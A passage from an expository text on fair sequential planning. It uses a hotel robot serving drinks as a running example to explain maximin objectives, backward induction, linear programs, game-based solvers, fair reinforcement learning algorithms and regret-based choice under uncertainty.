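The best arrangement therefore depends on what the systems distribute. Taxes suit grants and wages, as long as someone collects the money and pays it out. For pain relief, each system should guarantee a minimum, since another system may not make up for its failure. Two robots that choose the drinks and the music for the same hotel guests could share a record, take turns, and delete the record at check-out. If the manager also wants the benefit of planning, the robots will have to tell each other what they could offer next.

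## How a fair plan is computed

A robot that knows every option and has a fairness rule still has to find the best plan. It can't try every plan, because choosing one of four cups on each of 17 evenings gives 4¹⁷, or about 17 billion, possible sequences. Planning programs normally avoid this search by working backwards from the last step. This method works when the goal is a sum, such as one guest's total enjoyment, but it fails for maximin.

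### Working backwards from the last evening

Suppose one guest stays from Monday to Wednesday and the hotel has two lemons. The weather is getting hotter, so a lemonade is worth 4 to him on Monday, 6 on Tuesday and 7 on Wednesday. A glass of water is always worth 1.

The robot starts with Wednesday, which is worth 7 if a lemon is left and 1 if not. On Tuesday, if it has two lemons, it can serve lemonade on both days for a total of 6 + 7 = 13. If it has one lemon, saving it gives 1 + 7 = 8 and using it gives 6 + 1 = 7, so the robot saves it. On Monday, serving lemonade leaves one lemon and gives a total of 4 + 8 = 12. Serving water leaves two lemons and gives 1 + 13 = 14, so the robot serves the guest water.

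This method is called backward induction. The general rule behind it is Bellman's equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

Jₜ(s) = maxₐ [R(s, a) + Σₛ′ T(s, a, s′) Jₜ₊₁(s′)].

Here Jₜ(s) is the most the robot can expect to collect from step t onwards if it is in situation s, and J is 0 after the last step. For each step, the robot goes through every situation, action and possible next situation, so the work is proportional to h|S|²|A|. Doubling the number of evenings only doubles the work, although it squares the number of sequences.

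The method works because the past doesn't affect the best way to continue. If the guest has already collected 20, the total for every continuation rises by 20, so the ranking of the continuations stays the same. The robot can work out the best plan for Tuesday before it knows what happened on Monday.

Under maximin, the past does matter. If the robot served the third cup on Monday (4 for A, 11 for B), its best choice on Tuesday is the fourth (12 for A, 2 for B), and vice versa. A robot that plans Tuesday without knowing who is behind picks the second cup (5 for A, 8 for B). When it then plans Monday around that choice, the highest floor it can reach is 10, so it misses the combination of the third and fourth cups, which has a floor of 13.

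*gTLO* (2022), which presents a learning method for several objectives, describes additive scores. A score f is additive if f(r) + f(r′) = f(r + r′). Any fixed weighting of the guests' utilities is additive, but the minimum isn't, as we saw when comparing the floor with the sum of the minimums.

Planners often start with some policy, work out what it would bring in future, use that to choose the best action for now, and repeat until nothing changes. *On Welfare-Centric Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Cousins, Asadi and colleagues, 2024) shows that this can go on forever under maximin, which favours whatever leaves the worst-off person with the most. Suppose the robot has one ticket to give away every evening, worth 1 to whoever gets it, and the discount factor is 0.9. If its current policy gives every ticket to A, A can expect 9 from the evenings after tonight and B can expect nothing, so maximin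 gives tonight's ticket to B. The same reasoning applies every evening, so the next policy gives every ticket to B. The one after that gives every ticket to A, and the policy keeps switching without ever sharing the tickets.

### A linear program

The lowest expected total is easier to maximise if the robot stops choosing actions one at a time and instead chooses how often it will take each action in each situation. Let xₜ(s, a) be the probability that the robot is in situation s at step t and takes action a. A person's expected total is then a weighted sum of these probabilities. Zhang and Shah (2015), in *On Fairness in Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, use this to write maximin as a linear program, a type of problem that standard software solves exactly:

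maximise z, subject to

- z ≤ Σₜ Σₛ Σₐ xₜ(s, a) rᵢ(s, a) for every person i
- Σₐ x₁(s, a) = 1 if s is the starting situation, and 0 otherwise
- Σₐ xₜ(s, a) = Σₛ′ Σₐ xₜ₋₁(s′, a) T(s′, a, s) for every situation s and every later step t
- xₜ(s, a) ≥ 0.

The first line keeps z at or below everyone's expected total, so maximizing z maximizes the lowest total. The next two lines keep the probabilities consistent by requiring that the robot start in one place and that the chance of being in a situation equal the total chance of arriving there from the step before. To turn the solution into a policy, the robot divides each xₜ(s, a) by the sum of xₜ over all actions in situation s, which gives the probability of choosing action a there.

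For an endless sequence, one set of frequencies x(s, a) covers all steps, with later visits counting for less. The consistency condition becomes

Σₐ x(s′, a) = b(s′) + γ Σₛ Σₐ x(s, a) T(s, a, s′),

where b(s′) is the chance of starting in s′.

The hotel cups, served forever, make a very small program because there is only one situation. Let p₁ to p₄ be the share of evenings on which the robot serves each cup, and count the first cup as 3 for A and 4 for B. The robot maximises z subject to

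- z ≤ 3p₁ + 5p₂ + 4p₃ + 12p₄ (A's average)
- z ≤ 4p₁ + 8p₂ + 11p₃ + 2p₄ (B's average)
- p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + p₄ = 1, with no share below 0.

The solution uses only the third and fourth cups. If the robot serves the fourth with probability q and the third otherwise, A averages 4 + 8q and B averages 11 − 9q. These are equal when q = 7/17, and each guest then averages 124/17, or about 7.29, an evening. Under the stepwise rule, A gets 5.

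The robot needs to randomise because no single cup served every evening does better than 5. Similarly, a policy that gives the tickets to the same guest every evening leaves someone with nothing, while a fair coin gives each guest half the tickets on average. An ordinary planning problem always has a best policy without randomness. Here the program has an extra condition for each person, and Zhang and Shah point out that meeting these conditions may take more than one action in the same situation. With n people, some best plan adds at most n − 1 extra actions across all situations and steps, so with two guests the robot has to randomise in at most one situation.

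Randomness makes the results vary. Over 17 evenings the robot serves the fourth cup seven times on average, but it could easily serve it nine times, and then A gets 140 and B only 106. A robot that kept count could serve it exactly seven times and give each guest 124. Zhang and Shah also warn that random choice is sometimes unacceptable, for example in deciding which patient may use critical medical equipment.

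The best frequencies also depend on where the sequence starts. In an example from Cousins and colleagues, one person gets a head start. Suppose A receives a gift worth 3 the evening before the first ticket. With a discount factor of 0.9, the tickets are worth 9 in total, so the robot should give A each ticket with probability 1/3. A then gets 3 + 9 × 1/3 = 6, and B gets 9 × 2/3 = 6. If B got the gift, the probabilities would be reversed. An ordinary planner can find one policy that is best from every starting point, but a maximin planner may need a different policy for each.

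Cousins and colleagues extend the method to other rules by replacing z with any concave measure of people's expected totals, meaning one that never gives a higher score to a more unequal split of the same total. The problem is then no longer linear, but the solution time still grows only as a power of the number of situations and actions. For the linear program, Zhang and Shah give an amount of work proportional to N^3.5, where N = h|S||A| is the number of frequencies. Doubling the number of evenings can therefore multiply the work by about 11, a serious problem when there are many situations.

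### A planner against an opponent

A faster method turns maximin into a series of ordinary planning problems. It treats the problem as a game between the robot and an opponent who puts a weight wᵢ on each person, with the weights adding up to 1. The robot chooses a policy π to maximise Σᵢ wᵢVᵢ(π), the weighted sum of people's expected totals, and the opponent chooses the weights to minimise it. The opponent's best reply to any policy is to put all the weight on whoever is worst off, so the robot can do well only by raising the lowest total.

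When the weights are fixed, the robot has a single reward, Σᵢ wᵢrᵢ, so it can use backward induction again. This is useful because von Neumann's minimax theorem implies that the highest score the robot can guarantee against every set of weights equals the lowest score the opponent can hold it to by choosing the weights.

For the hotel cups, let w be the weight on A. The third cup scores 11 − 7w and the fourth scores 2 + 10w. The opponent's best choice is w = 9/17, where these scores are equal, because any other weight gives one of the two cups a higher score. Both then score 124/17, or 7.29 as before, while the second cup scores 6.41 and the first scores less than 4. We used the same weights earlier to show that 124 is the limit for 17 evenings.

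To produce a fair plan, the robot has to find the right mixture of cups as well as the right weights. At weights of 9/17 and 8/17, the third and fourth cups score the same, so a robot that maximises the weighted sum could serve the third cup every evening and leave A with 4.

Zhang and Shah (2014), in *Fairness in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision-Making*, find the weights and the mixture together by starting with a small version of the game and enlarging it. For the cups it goes like this:

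1. Start with one policy, such as always serving the fourth cup, and one person, A. The score is 12.
2. Check whether anyone does worse under this policy. B gets 2, so add B to the game. The opponent now puts all the weight on B.
3. Find the best policy for those weights by ordinary planning. It is to serve the third cup, which gives B 11, so add it to the game.
4. Solve the game with these two policies and two people. The robot mixes the cups 10 to 7, the weights become 9/17 and 8/17, and the score is 7.29.
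5. Check again. No other policy scores higher at these weights and nobody else is worse off, so stop.

The first and second cups never enter the game. The robot can also stop early and know how far its current mixture might be from the best. The lowest total under that mixture is a lower limit on the best floor, and the best score against the current weights is an upper limit. In step 3 these limits are 2 and 11, and in step 5 they are equal.

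Zhang and Shah add a small multiple of the average to the maximin score, giving minᵢ Vᵢ + (ε/n) Σᵢ Vᵢ, so that the robot never picks a plan when another is better for someone and worse for nobody. This breaks ties differently from leximin. If three people could get (1, 5, 5) or (1, 2, 9), a robot using leximin would choose the first, but one using Zhang and Shah's score would choose the second because its total is 12 instead of 11.

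They tested the method on a simulated factory that makes complex products in stages. Each stage has a work cell, and the planner can move resources between neighbouring cells. Here the "people" are the cells, and each cell's utility is the number of part-finished products it can process. The linear program found the best plan, while the game method used an approximate planner in step 3:

| Cells | Resources | Time, linear program | Time, game | Lowest total, linear program | Lowest total, game |
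|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12 | 68 seconds | 11 seconds | 157.67 | 154.24 |
| 4 | 20 | 22 minutes | 35 seconds | 250.59 | 239.87 |
| 5 | 10 | 90 minutes | 49 seconds | 104.33 | 97.48 |
| 5 | 20 | – | 5 minutes | – | 189.62 |
| 6 | 18 | – | 43 minutes | – | 153.63 |

The game method was up to about 110 times as fast, but its floor was 2 to 7 percent lower. It is unclear how much of the speed comes from the game itself. A reviewer for NIPS, the conference that published the paper, wanted a comparison with the approximate planner alone, since Zhang and Shah credit that planner with most of the gain. Zhang and Shah replied that the game makes the approximation usable, because nobody had shown how to apply it to maximin directly.

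A second comparison used four cells and 20 resources. Maxsum gave the cells totals of 117, 184, 291 and 444. The fair plan gave each cell 251, which more than doubled the lowest total and reduced the sum by about 3 percent. When no cell shared anything, the totals ranged from 180 to 235, so every cell did better under the fair plan than without sharing.

### Four kinds of maximin

Another reviewer had a more fundamental objection, to the method's use of expected values. Suppose two people can each receive 1, or toss a coin that gives one of them 4 and the other 0. The method picks the toss because each person expects 2. But if the two are cells in a factory, which can finish no more products than its slowest cell, the toss always leaves the factory with no finished products. Zhang and Shah replied that the toss makes sense when the problem repeats many times, and that the alternative, ex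 post maximin, is hard to compute.

In their 2015 paper, Zhang and Shah treated that alternative as a separate criterion and used an assembly line as the example. They compared four criteria, which differ in when they take the minimum. For example, suppose that on Monday the robot tosses a coin to choose between a present worth 4 to A and a different one worth 8 to B. On Tuesday it serves a drink worth 3 to A and 1 to B.

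| Criterion | Formula | Score in the example |
|---|---|---|
| MMEU (lowest expected total) | minᵢ E[Σₜ rᵢ,ₜ] | 5 |
| MEMU (expected lowest total) | E[minᵢ Σₜ rᵢ,ₜ] | 2 |
| Greedy MMEU (lowest expectation at each step) | Gₜ = minᵢ E[rᵢ,ₜ + Gₜ₊₁] | 3 |
| Greedy MEMU (expected sum of each step's lowest) | E[Σₜ minᵢ rᵢ,ₜ] | 1 |

The MMEU score is 5 because each guest expects a total of 5. The actual totals are either 7 and 1 or 3 and 9. The lower totals, 1 and 3, average 2, which is the MEMU score. Under greedy MMEU, Tuesday is worth 1, and Monday adds 2, the lower of the two guests' expected presents that day. Under greedy MEMU, Monday adds nothing because one guest always gets no present on Monday.

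MMEU is the ex ante maximin rule from the concert ticket example, and MEMU is the ex post version. The two greedy criteria are new here and more far-sighted than the stepwise rule. When the robot chose between drinks L and R on Monday, choosing L meant that A got nothing on Tuesday. Under both greedy criteria, L scores 3 and R scores 7, so the robot chooses R, as it does under the look-ahead rule. But under neither criterion can A's good evening make up for his bad one. In the hotel cups example, the robot serves the second cup every time under both criteria, and A gets 5 an evening.

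Greedy criteria have the advantage of being fast to compute. Only a single number has to be passed back from each step, so backward induction can find the plan, and the amount of computation grows only in proportion to the number of evenings. The resulting policy also needs no randomness.

Zhang and Shah proved that no policy scores higher under MEMU or either greedy criterion than under MMEU, and that greedy MEMU gives the lowest score of all. They conclude that judging fairness in finer detail lowers the best performance a system can reach. This doesn't follow from the scores alone, because each criterion measures something different, and the same drinks may score low on a strict measure and high on a lenient one. But no plan gives the worst-off person a higher expected total than the MMEU plan.

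They recommend MMEU for cloud computing, because customers care about average service over time. For traffic lights they recommend greedy MMEU, because a plan that is fair over the day might leave some drivers waiting a very long time at a red light. Greedy MEMU suits mobile networks, because users notice the bandwidth they get at each moment.

Zhang and Shah had an exact method for every criterion except MEMU. For MEMU, they suggested using the MMEU plan, which provides limits on the best MEMU score. The MMEU score is an upper limit, and the average lowest total across simulations of the MMEU plan is a lower limit. These limits are sometimes far apart. When the robot could exchange the concert ticket for two drinks worth 0.4 each, the MMEU plan is the coin toss, and the limits are 0 and 0.5. The best MEMU score is 0.4, which the robot gets by serving the drinks.

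### Adding running totals to the situation

MEMU can be solved exactly if the robot treats what each person already has as part of the situation. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* (Vamplew and Foale, 2026) gives an example with two steps. At the first step, one of two people gets 4 by chance and the other gets 0. At the second, the robot chooses which of them gets another 4. If it knows who was lucky, it helps the other person, and both always end with 4. If it doesn't know, it helps the wrong person half the time, and the lower total averages 2.

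With the totals included, Bellman's equation becomes

Jₜ(s, U) = maxₐ Σₛ′ T(s, a, s′) Jₜ₊₁(s′, U + r(s, a)),

where U lists everyone's total so far. At the end, J is simply the lowest number in U. The robot then plans backwards as usual, except that it prepares a separate answer for every set of totals it might have reached. For Tuesday in the hotel, it works out one answer for totals of 4 and 11 and another for 12 and 2, so it finds the pair of cups with a floor of 13.

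*AETDICE* (2026) shows how to turn this into an ordinary reward, so that existing planning and learning programs can use it. The reward for each action is the amount by which it changes the final score, which for maximin is

minᵢ [Uᵢ + rᵢ(s, a)] − minᵢ Uᵢ.

If the robot serves the third cup and then the fourth, the lower total rises from 0 to 4 and then to 13, so the rewards are 4 and 9. The rewards always add up to the final lower total because the intermediate totals cancel out. For maxsum, each reward is the sum of tonight's utilities, so the robot can leave the totals out.

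The disadvantage is that the robot must plan for many more situations. If each drink is worth a whole number from 0 to 12, a guest's total after 17 evenings can take 205 values. Two guests have up to 205², or about 42,000, pairs of totals. Five guests have up to about 360 billion combinations, and the robot may have to combine each of these with every possible state of the kitchen. With n guests, doubling the stay multiplies the number of combinations by about 2ⁿ, which is manageable for two guests but takes far more computation for ten. Rounding the utilities reduces the number of possible totals but makes them less accurate. Rounding each utility to the nearest multiple of 2 changes it by at most 1, so a total over 17 evenings is wrong by at most 17.

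The linear program maximises the lowest expected total from a known starting point. To follow its plan, the robot may have to randomise, but it needn't keep track of what people have received. This method maximises the expected lowest total, which does require keeping track, though the robot never needs to randomise.

Remembering is difficult because the robot has to find out what each person actually got. Vamplew and Foale point out that it must keep doing this after training. Engineers can use thermal cameras and motion sensors to train an ordinary robot to fold clothes, then remove them once it has learned. A robot whose choices depend on running totals still needs the measurements after it stops learning. In the hotel, it would have to ask the guests every evening how much they enjoyed their drinks.

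One solution is to predict the rewards with a model. But if the robot can't see who was lucky in the two-step example, the model records the average, (2,2), and the robot again helps the wrong person half the time. Suppose the robot also has a safe plan that always gives both people 3. If it can see the rewards, it should choose the gamble, which brings both people to 4. Otherwise, it should choose the safe plan, because the gamble scores only 2. Vamplew and Foale therefore advise engineers to train the robot with the same information it will have when it is used.

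Researchers disagree about which score to maximise. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that only maximising the fairness of people's expected totals, not the average fairness of their actual totals, can properly guarantee fair treatment. Vamplew and Foale think the choice depends on the task. Their view seems right, because fair expected shares may be enough for a concert ticket but not for pain relief.

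### Learning what the actions do

All these methods assume that the robot knows how its actions change the situation and how much each person gains. A new hotel robot would have to learn this by serving drinks and watching what happens, which is called reinforcement learning.

A robot that serves several guests has to explore more widely than a robot with one user, because the fairest option may not be any guest's favourite. Cousins and colleagues describe a choice between three options that give guests A and B rewards of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (2/3, 2/3). If the guests took turns controlling the robot, A would soon settle on the first option and B on the second, and neither would have much reason to try the third. Yet the third is the fairest, because it gives each guest 2/3, while tossing a coin between the other two gives each only 1/2 on average.

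Cousins and colleagues designed an algorithm called E4 to compute a fair plan. It counts a situation as known once it has tried every action there often enough. In an unknown situation, it takes the action it has tried least there. In a known one, it checks whether it has a reasonable chance of reaching an unknown situation within a set number of steps. If so, it explores. If not, it computes the fairest policy from what it has learned.

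E4's guarantee has two parts, which hold together with probability at least 1 − δ. Every policy it puts forward scores within ε of the best possible one, and the number of exploratory actions has a limit. Leaving out a constant factor, the limit is

|S|²|A| × (X log X)³ × log(|S||A|g/δ), with X = λR / (ε(1 − γ)),

where the first logarithm has base 1/γ, R is the largest reward, g is the number of people and λ measures how strongly the fairness score reacts to small errors (1 for maximin). Serving more people costs little, because g appears only inside a logarithm. Accuracy is expensive, since halving ε multiplies the limit by more than eight.

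Suppose a hotel has ten situations, four drinks, two guests, rewards of up to 12 and a discount factor of 0.9. If the robot must come within 5 of the best floor with 95 percent confidence, the formula gives about a trillion exploratory drinks. This is a worst-case limit, and a real robot might need far fewer, but the guarantee alone gives a hotel no practical assurance.

The guarantee also doesn't cover the Nash rule, which Cousins and colleagues write as the geometric mean of people's utilities. This score changes too sharply when someone's utility is near zero. If A's utility is 0 and B's is 100, the score is 0, but if A's is 0.01, the score is 1. A tiny error in A's utility can therefore cause a large error in the score.

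Learning is easier if the robot's choices don't change its later options. *Bandit Max-Min Fair Allocation* (2025) studies a planner that hands out items to people in each of T rounds without knowing in advance how much each person values them. The planner's regret is how far the worst-off person's total value falls short of what the planner could have achieved with that knowledge. When T is large enough, regret grows roughly with the square root of T, so the shortfall per round roughly halves each time the number of rounds quadruples. No algorithm can avoid growth of that order. The items go to individual people, so the result applies more directly to dividing lemons than to choosing a drink that two guests share.

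For larger problems, researchers have adapted the game between planner and opponent. *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning* has a version that updates both the policy and the weights after every episode, but the engineer has to supply the best achievable floor in advance. *Intersectional Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Large State and Constraint Spaces* (2025) uses a similar game between a learner and a "regulator" to protect many overlapping groups, with an approximate guarantee.

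An opponent who always puts all the weight on whoever is worst off can keep the learner from settling down. If A is behind, the learner moves towards the fourth cup until B is behind, and then it moves back. The average of all its policies may be fair even though the one in use on the day training stops is not. Byeon, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Max-Min Criterion*, deal with this by making the weights change gradually. In their algorithm, ERAM, each new weight is proportional to

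wᵢ^β × exp(−(1 − β)Vᵢ / τ),

where β controls how much of the old weight remains and τ how evenly the weights are spread. If the weights are equal, A has 12 and B has 2, then β = 0.9 and τ = 1 give new weights of about 0.27 and 0.73. The opponent now favours B without ignoring A. ERAM also rewards the learner for keeping some randomness in its choices.

Byeon and colleagues proved that the policy itself converges, not just its average over time. With a fixed step size, the data needed for each action in each situation grows in proportion to the number of people and to 1/(1 − γ)³, where γ is the discount factor. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 therefore multiplies the data needed by 1,000. Halving the permitted error requires about four times as much data.

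But the proof requires a very large τ. For the hotel cups with a discount factor of 0.9, τ must be at least about 16 million, while the guests' totals can differ by at most 100. Each weight then settles within about 0.000002 of 0.5. The policy the proof guarantees is therefore close to maxsum with some randomness added, not to maximin. A smaller τ brings the goal closer to maximin, but the proof no longer applies.

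The evidence that ERAM produces fair policies therefore comes mainly from experiments. Byeon and colleagues simulated traffic lights at a four-road junction, where the robot tries to reduce the waiting time on the worst road. They also tested a variant, ARAM, that gives extra weight to roads whose waiting times tend to rise and fall with those on the worst road. The table shows the total waiting time on the worst road or lane, so lower is better.

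| Method | Four roads | Four roads, uneven traffic | Sixteen lanes, uneven traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARAM | **1,160** | **2,696** | **15,043** |
| ERAM | 1,387 | 2,732 | 17,334 |
| All weight on the worst road | 1,731 | 3,501 | 21,663 |
| Average of the lowest totals | 1,838 | 3,053 | 17,792 |
| Average over all roads | 2,774 | 4,245 | 27,499 |

On four roads with even traffic, ARAM cut the worst road's waiting time by 58 percent compared with a learner that minimised the average. ARAM took about two hours to train, while an earlier method that also directly maximises the lowest expected total took almost six. The comparison is a little unfair to the method in the fourth row, which learns to maximise the expected lowest total but is scored on the lowest expected total.

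Several robots may act at once, for example when each controls the lights at one junction. Ten junctions with three settings each have 3¹⁰, or 59,049, joint actions, so a single planner soon becomes impractical as junctions are added. *α-fair heterogeneous agent reinforcement learning* (2026) gives a method for robots that share an α-fair goal. Each update has a guaranteed minimum improvement, which is reduced by a penalty for changing the policy too much at once. If someone's expected total can be as low as 0.5, one part of this penalty is about 5,000 times as large at α = 10 as at α = 1. A higher α brings the goal closer to maximin, so the robots must change their policies in smaller steps to be sure of improving.

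A robot makes mistakes while it learns, and those mistakes affect people. Cousins and colleagues warn that exploratory actions may burden some groups unfairly and that somebody should monitor this. An engineer can reduce the risk by starting from the policy already in use and accepting only changes that make nobody worse off, which researchers have tried in medicine. Cousins and colleagues object that this treats the existing policy as the standard, including any bias in it. If the hotel has always served A's favourite drink, the robot could never change it, because any other drink would leave A worse off.

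## When looking ahead should not be trusted

A robot that knows its guests' tastes perfectly can still leave one of them worse off if it never finishes its plan. To raise the lowest total, it gives one guest less tonight and plans to make up for it later. That guest is sure to lose something tonight and may never be compensated, because he may leave early, the robot may break down or the manager may replace it. Under the stepwise rule, no guest has to rely on a later drink to make up for a loss.

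### If the robot stops early

Suppose the guests have booked two evenings, but there is a probability q that the robot stops after the first. The lower of the two guests' totals then depends on the plan and on whether the robot finishes it:

| Plan | If the robot stops | If it carries on | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second cup twice | 5 | 10 | 10 − 5q |
| Third cup, then fourth | 4 | 13 | 13 − 9q |
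| Fourth cup, then third | 2 | 13 | 13 − 11q |

Let q be the probability that the robot stops after one cup, and let the floor be the lower of the two people's totals. Serving the third cup (4 for A, 11 for B) and then the fourth (12 for A, 2 for B) has an expected floor of 13 − 9q. Serving the second cup (5 for A, 8 for B) twice has an expected floor of 10 − 5q, so the first plan is better on average when q is below 3/4. If the fourth cup comes before the third, q must be below 1/2. In general, if a plan lowers the floor by L when the robot stops and raises it by G when the robot carries on, compared with the alternative, the plan is better on average when q is below G / (G + L). Here G is 3 in both cases, and L is 1 if the third cup comes first and 3 if the fourth does.

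A designer who guards against the worst case ignores q. The worst results of the three plans are 5, 4 and 2, so the robot keeps serving the second cup even if guests almost never leave early.

The average has the opposite fault, because it can lead the robot to choose a plan that few people would call fair. Suppose the options are (1,1), (K,0) and (0,K), with K = 1,000. Serving (1000,0) and then (0,1000) has a higher expected floor than serving (1,1) twice whenever q is below 998/999. If q is 0.99, the robot would give one guest 1,000 and the other nothing, with a 1 percent chance of serving the other guest later.

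The floor also doesn't show how much each guest gives up. If the third cup comes first, A gives up 1, because he gets 4 instead of the 5 he would have had from the second cup. If the fourth comes first, B gives up 6, because he gets 2 instead of 8. When the robot served bottled juice on Monday to save the fruit for Tuesday, both guests gave up the same amount and both could gain. They might regret the plan if the robot broke down, but neither could complain that he had waited for the other's benefit.

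Small risks add up when compensation is far in the future. If the service has a 10 percent chance of ending each evening, a drink promised for tomorrow has a 90 percent chance of arriving, but one promised for two weeks from now has only a 23 percent chance.

### Safeguards and what they cost

The simplest safeguard is to serve first the drink that leaves the smallest shortfall. The best plan for 17 evenings has ten third cups and seven fourth cups. If the robot starts with the third cup and alternates for as long as it can, the lower total is below the stepwise rule's only on the first evening, by 1. If it serves all seven fourth cups first, B has 14 after a week, whereas the stepwise rule would have given each guest at least 35 by then. The order doesn't affect the final totals if the same drinks are available every evening. But the robot can't choose the order freely when today's drink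 determines tomorrow's options, and in this case A is always the one who waits.

A minimum share at every step protects people more directly. We saw that guaranteeing each guest 3 every evening rules out the fourth cup and removes the whole benefit of planning. Applying the guarantee to totals so far sacrifices much less. If nobody may have less than 5t after t evenings, which is what the stepwise rule guarantees, the robot must start with the second cup. The floor falls from 13 to 10 if the stay lasts two evenings, but if it lasts three, the robot can serve the second, fourth and third cups and still reach 21. Some people want fairness at every moment for its own sake, but here it ensures that stopping early can't leave the worst-off guest with less than the stepwise rule would have.

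That guarantee suits drinks but not pain relief, where a good day can't make up for a bad one.

A third safeguard is to plan only a short way ahead and re-plan often. Suppose the robot remembers the totals, plans for tonight and tomorrow, serves tonight's drink and then plans again. With the hotel's cups, this reaches the best possible floor for every stay of up to six evenings. Over 17 evenings, it reaches a floor of 120 instead of 124.

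| Method | Lower total if the robot stops after one evening | Floor after two evenings | Floor after 17 evenings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan the whole stay | 4 | 13 | 124 |
| Plan two evenings at a time | 4 | 13 | 120 |
| At least 5 per evening so far | 5 | 10 | 121 |
| Assume every evening is the last | 5 | 10 | 115 |
| At least 3 every evening | 5 | 10 | 85 |

The fourth row is the running-total rule, because a robot that plans as if every evening were the last needs to consider only tonight's totals. Being this cautious about stopping early therefore loses 9 over 17 evenings, much less than the 39 lost by ignoring the past.

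Short horizons do more harm when the robot has to save something for later. In the earlier example, nine lemons must serve three guests who come on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday. A robot that plans two days at a time splits the lemons between the first two guests, so it serves 4.5 on Monday. On Tuesday it splits the remaining 4.5 between the second and third guests, who get 2.25 each. Planning for all three days would have given each guest 3.

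A public record lets people see what each guest is still owed, though it doesn't prevent a shortfall. It could list each drink, what each guest got from it, what he would have got from the fairest single drink, and when the robot intends to make up the difference. If the robot breaks down after serving the third cup, the manager can see that A is due his favourite and serve it himself. Without a record, people may not know that A gave anything up. Keeping one takes some work and means giving up some privacy.

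### When the model may be wrong

The test for q assumes that the designer knows q. Often he has only a few rival models of what will happen and no good way to assign probabilities to them. Halpern and Leung (2018), in *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret*, compare two ways of choosing in this situation. The first is to plan for the worst model. The second is to minimise regret, which is the gap between what an action achieves and the best the chooser could have achieved knowing the truth.

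In their example, a robot carrying 1,000 cupcakes falls down a flight of stairs. If the stairs are ten feet high, one cupcake is broken, which the client will accept. If they are fifteen feet high, ten are broken, which he won't. The robot can carry on, go back for new cupcakes, or open the box and check:

| Action | One broken | Ten broken | Worst result | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 10,000 | −10,000 | −10,000 | 10,000 |
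| Go back | 0 | 0 | **0** | 10,000 |
| Check | 5,001 | −4,999 | −4,999 | **4,999** |

A robot that plans for the worst case goes back, while one that minimises regret checks the box. The action with the highest expected utility is unstable, because raising the probability of either height from 50 to 51 percent is enough to change it.

In the hotel, the two models are "the robot stops after one evening" and "it carries on". The best possible floor is 5 if the robot stops and 13 if it carries on. Serving the second cup twice has a regret of 0 if it stops and 3 if it carries on. Serving the third cup and then the fourth has a regret of 1 if it stops and 0 if it carries on. A robot that minimises its largest regret therefore plans ahead and starts with the third cup, while one that plans for the worst case never plans ahead. Minimising regret seems better here because A can lose at most 1, but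 the worst case deserves more weight for pain relief.

Planning for the worst can also make a robot ignore evidence. Suppose a passer-by truthfully tells the delivery robot that the first 100 cupcakes are fine. This news is much more likely if one cupcake is broken than if ten are, but both models remain possible, so the worst case hasn't changed and the robot still goes back. Halpern and Leung give each model a weight and reduce the weight of models under which the evidence was less likely. If both weights start at 1, the news lowers the weight of the ten-broken model to about 0.39. The robot then carries on, because the largest weighted regret for doing so is about 3,900, compared with 4,999 for checking and 10,000 for going back. A hotel robot could use the same method to learn how often guests leave early, as long as the pattern is stable.

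Minimising regret has a drawback that matters a great deal for a planner, which is that the chooser may abandon its own plan. Halpern and Leung describe a diner who is allergic to either MSG or basil but doesn't know which. She first picks a restaurant and then orders. The Italian food contains basil, the Chinese stir-fry contains MSG, and plain rice is safe but dull. These utilities fit the regrets they report:

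| Meal | Allergic to MSG | Allergic to basil | Regret beforehand | Regret in the Chinese restaurant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 5 | −3 | 6 | – |
| Stir-fry | −2 | 3 | 7 | **2** |
| Rice | 0 | 0 | **5** | 3 |

Beforehand, the plan with the least regret is to go to the Chinese restaurant and order rice. Once she is there, the Italian meal is no longer available, so she stops comparing the other meals with it. The regret for rice falls from 5 to 3 and for stir-fry from 7 to 2, so she orders the stir-fry. With these utilities, she ends up with the meal that had the most regret at the start, although she has learned nothing about her allergy.

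The diner behaves like the naive robot that kept tossing a coin for the concert ticket. A sophisticated diner would foresee that she would change her mind and choose the Italian restaurant. In *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems*, Halpern and Leung (2015) examine a third remedy: the chooser keeps comparing her remaining options with the ones she has already given up. If the diner still counts the Italian meal, rice has a regret of 5 and stir-fry has a regret of 7, so she orders the rice as planned. Halpern and Leung proved that this always prevents such reversals if the chooser learns nothing along the way. It may not be enough if she does learn something.

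A robot that minimises regret must therefore keep a record of the plans it rejected as well as the totals. Planning for the worst case doesn't cause a reversal in the restaurant example, because rice has the best worst-case result throughout. But Halpern and Leung cite a proof that nearly every rule other than maximising expected utility can cause one.

No rule for handling uncertainty helps if the model leaves out the right option. Nashed and colleagues imagine a power plant whose planning model has only a high and a low price. When a normal price would be best, the plant charges the high one. If the model treats several neighbourhoods as one, the plant may cut off people who could have kept their power. A finer model would prevent both mistakes but would take more computation.

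### When people disagree about the future

Guests may also disagree about what will happen. Suppose A thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the robot will stop after one evening, and B thinks it is 60 percent. If the robot serves the third cup on the first evening and the fourth on the second, A expects 14.8 and B expects 11.8, each by his own estimate. They would expect 9.5 and 11.2 if it served the second cup both evenings, so both prefer the plan. B would refuse if the fourth cup came first, because he would then expect only 6.4, but A can be the one who waits because he is more confident that the robot will continue.

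*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) works out how a planner should act in general for its policy to be Pareto-optimal when each person judges his prospects by his own beliefs. In the paper's example, a robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90 percent sure the cake will be red, and Bob is 90 percent sure it will be green. Neither cares about the colour.

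If the robot splits the cake, Alice and Bob each get 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when the cake is red and to Bob when the cake is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both prefer this arrangement, which amounts to a bet on the cake's color.

A robot that maximises a sum with fixed weights can't carry out the bet. It gives Alice the whole cake only if her weight is above 2/3, and then it does so whatever the colour. Critch and Russell proved that the weights must change as the robot observes the world. After observations o₁ to oₜ, person i's weight is proportional to

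wᵢ × Pᵢ(o₁, …, oₜ),

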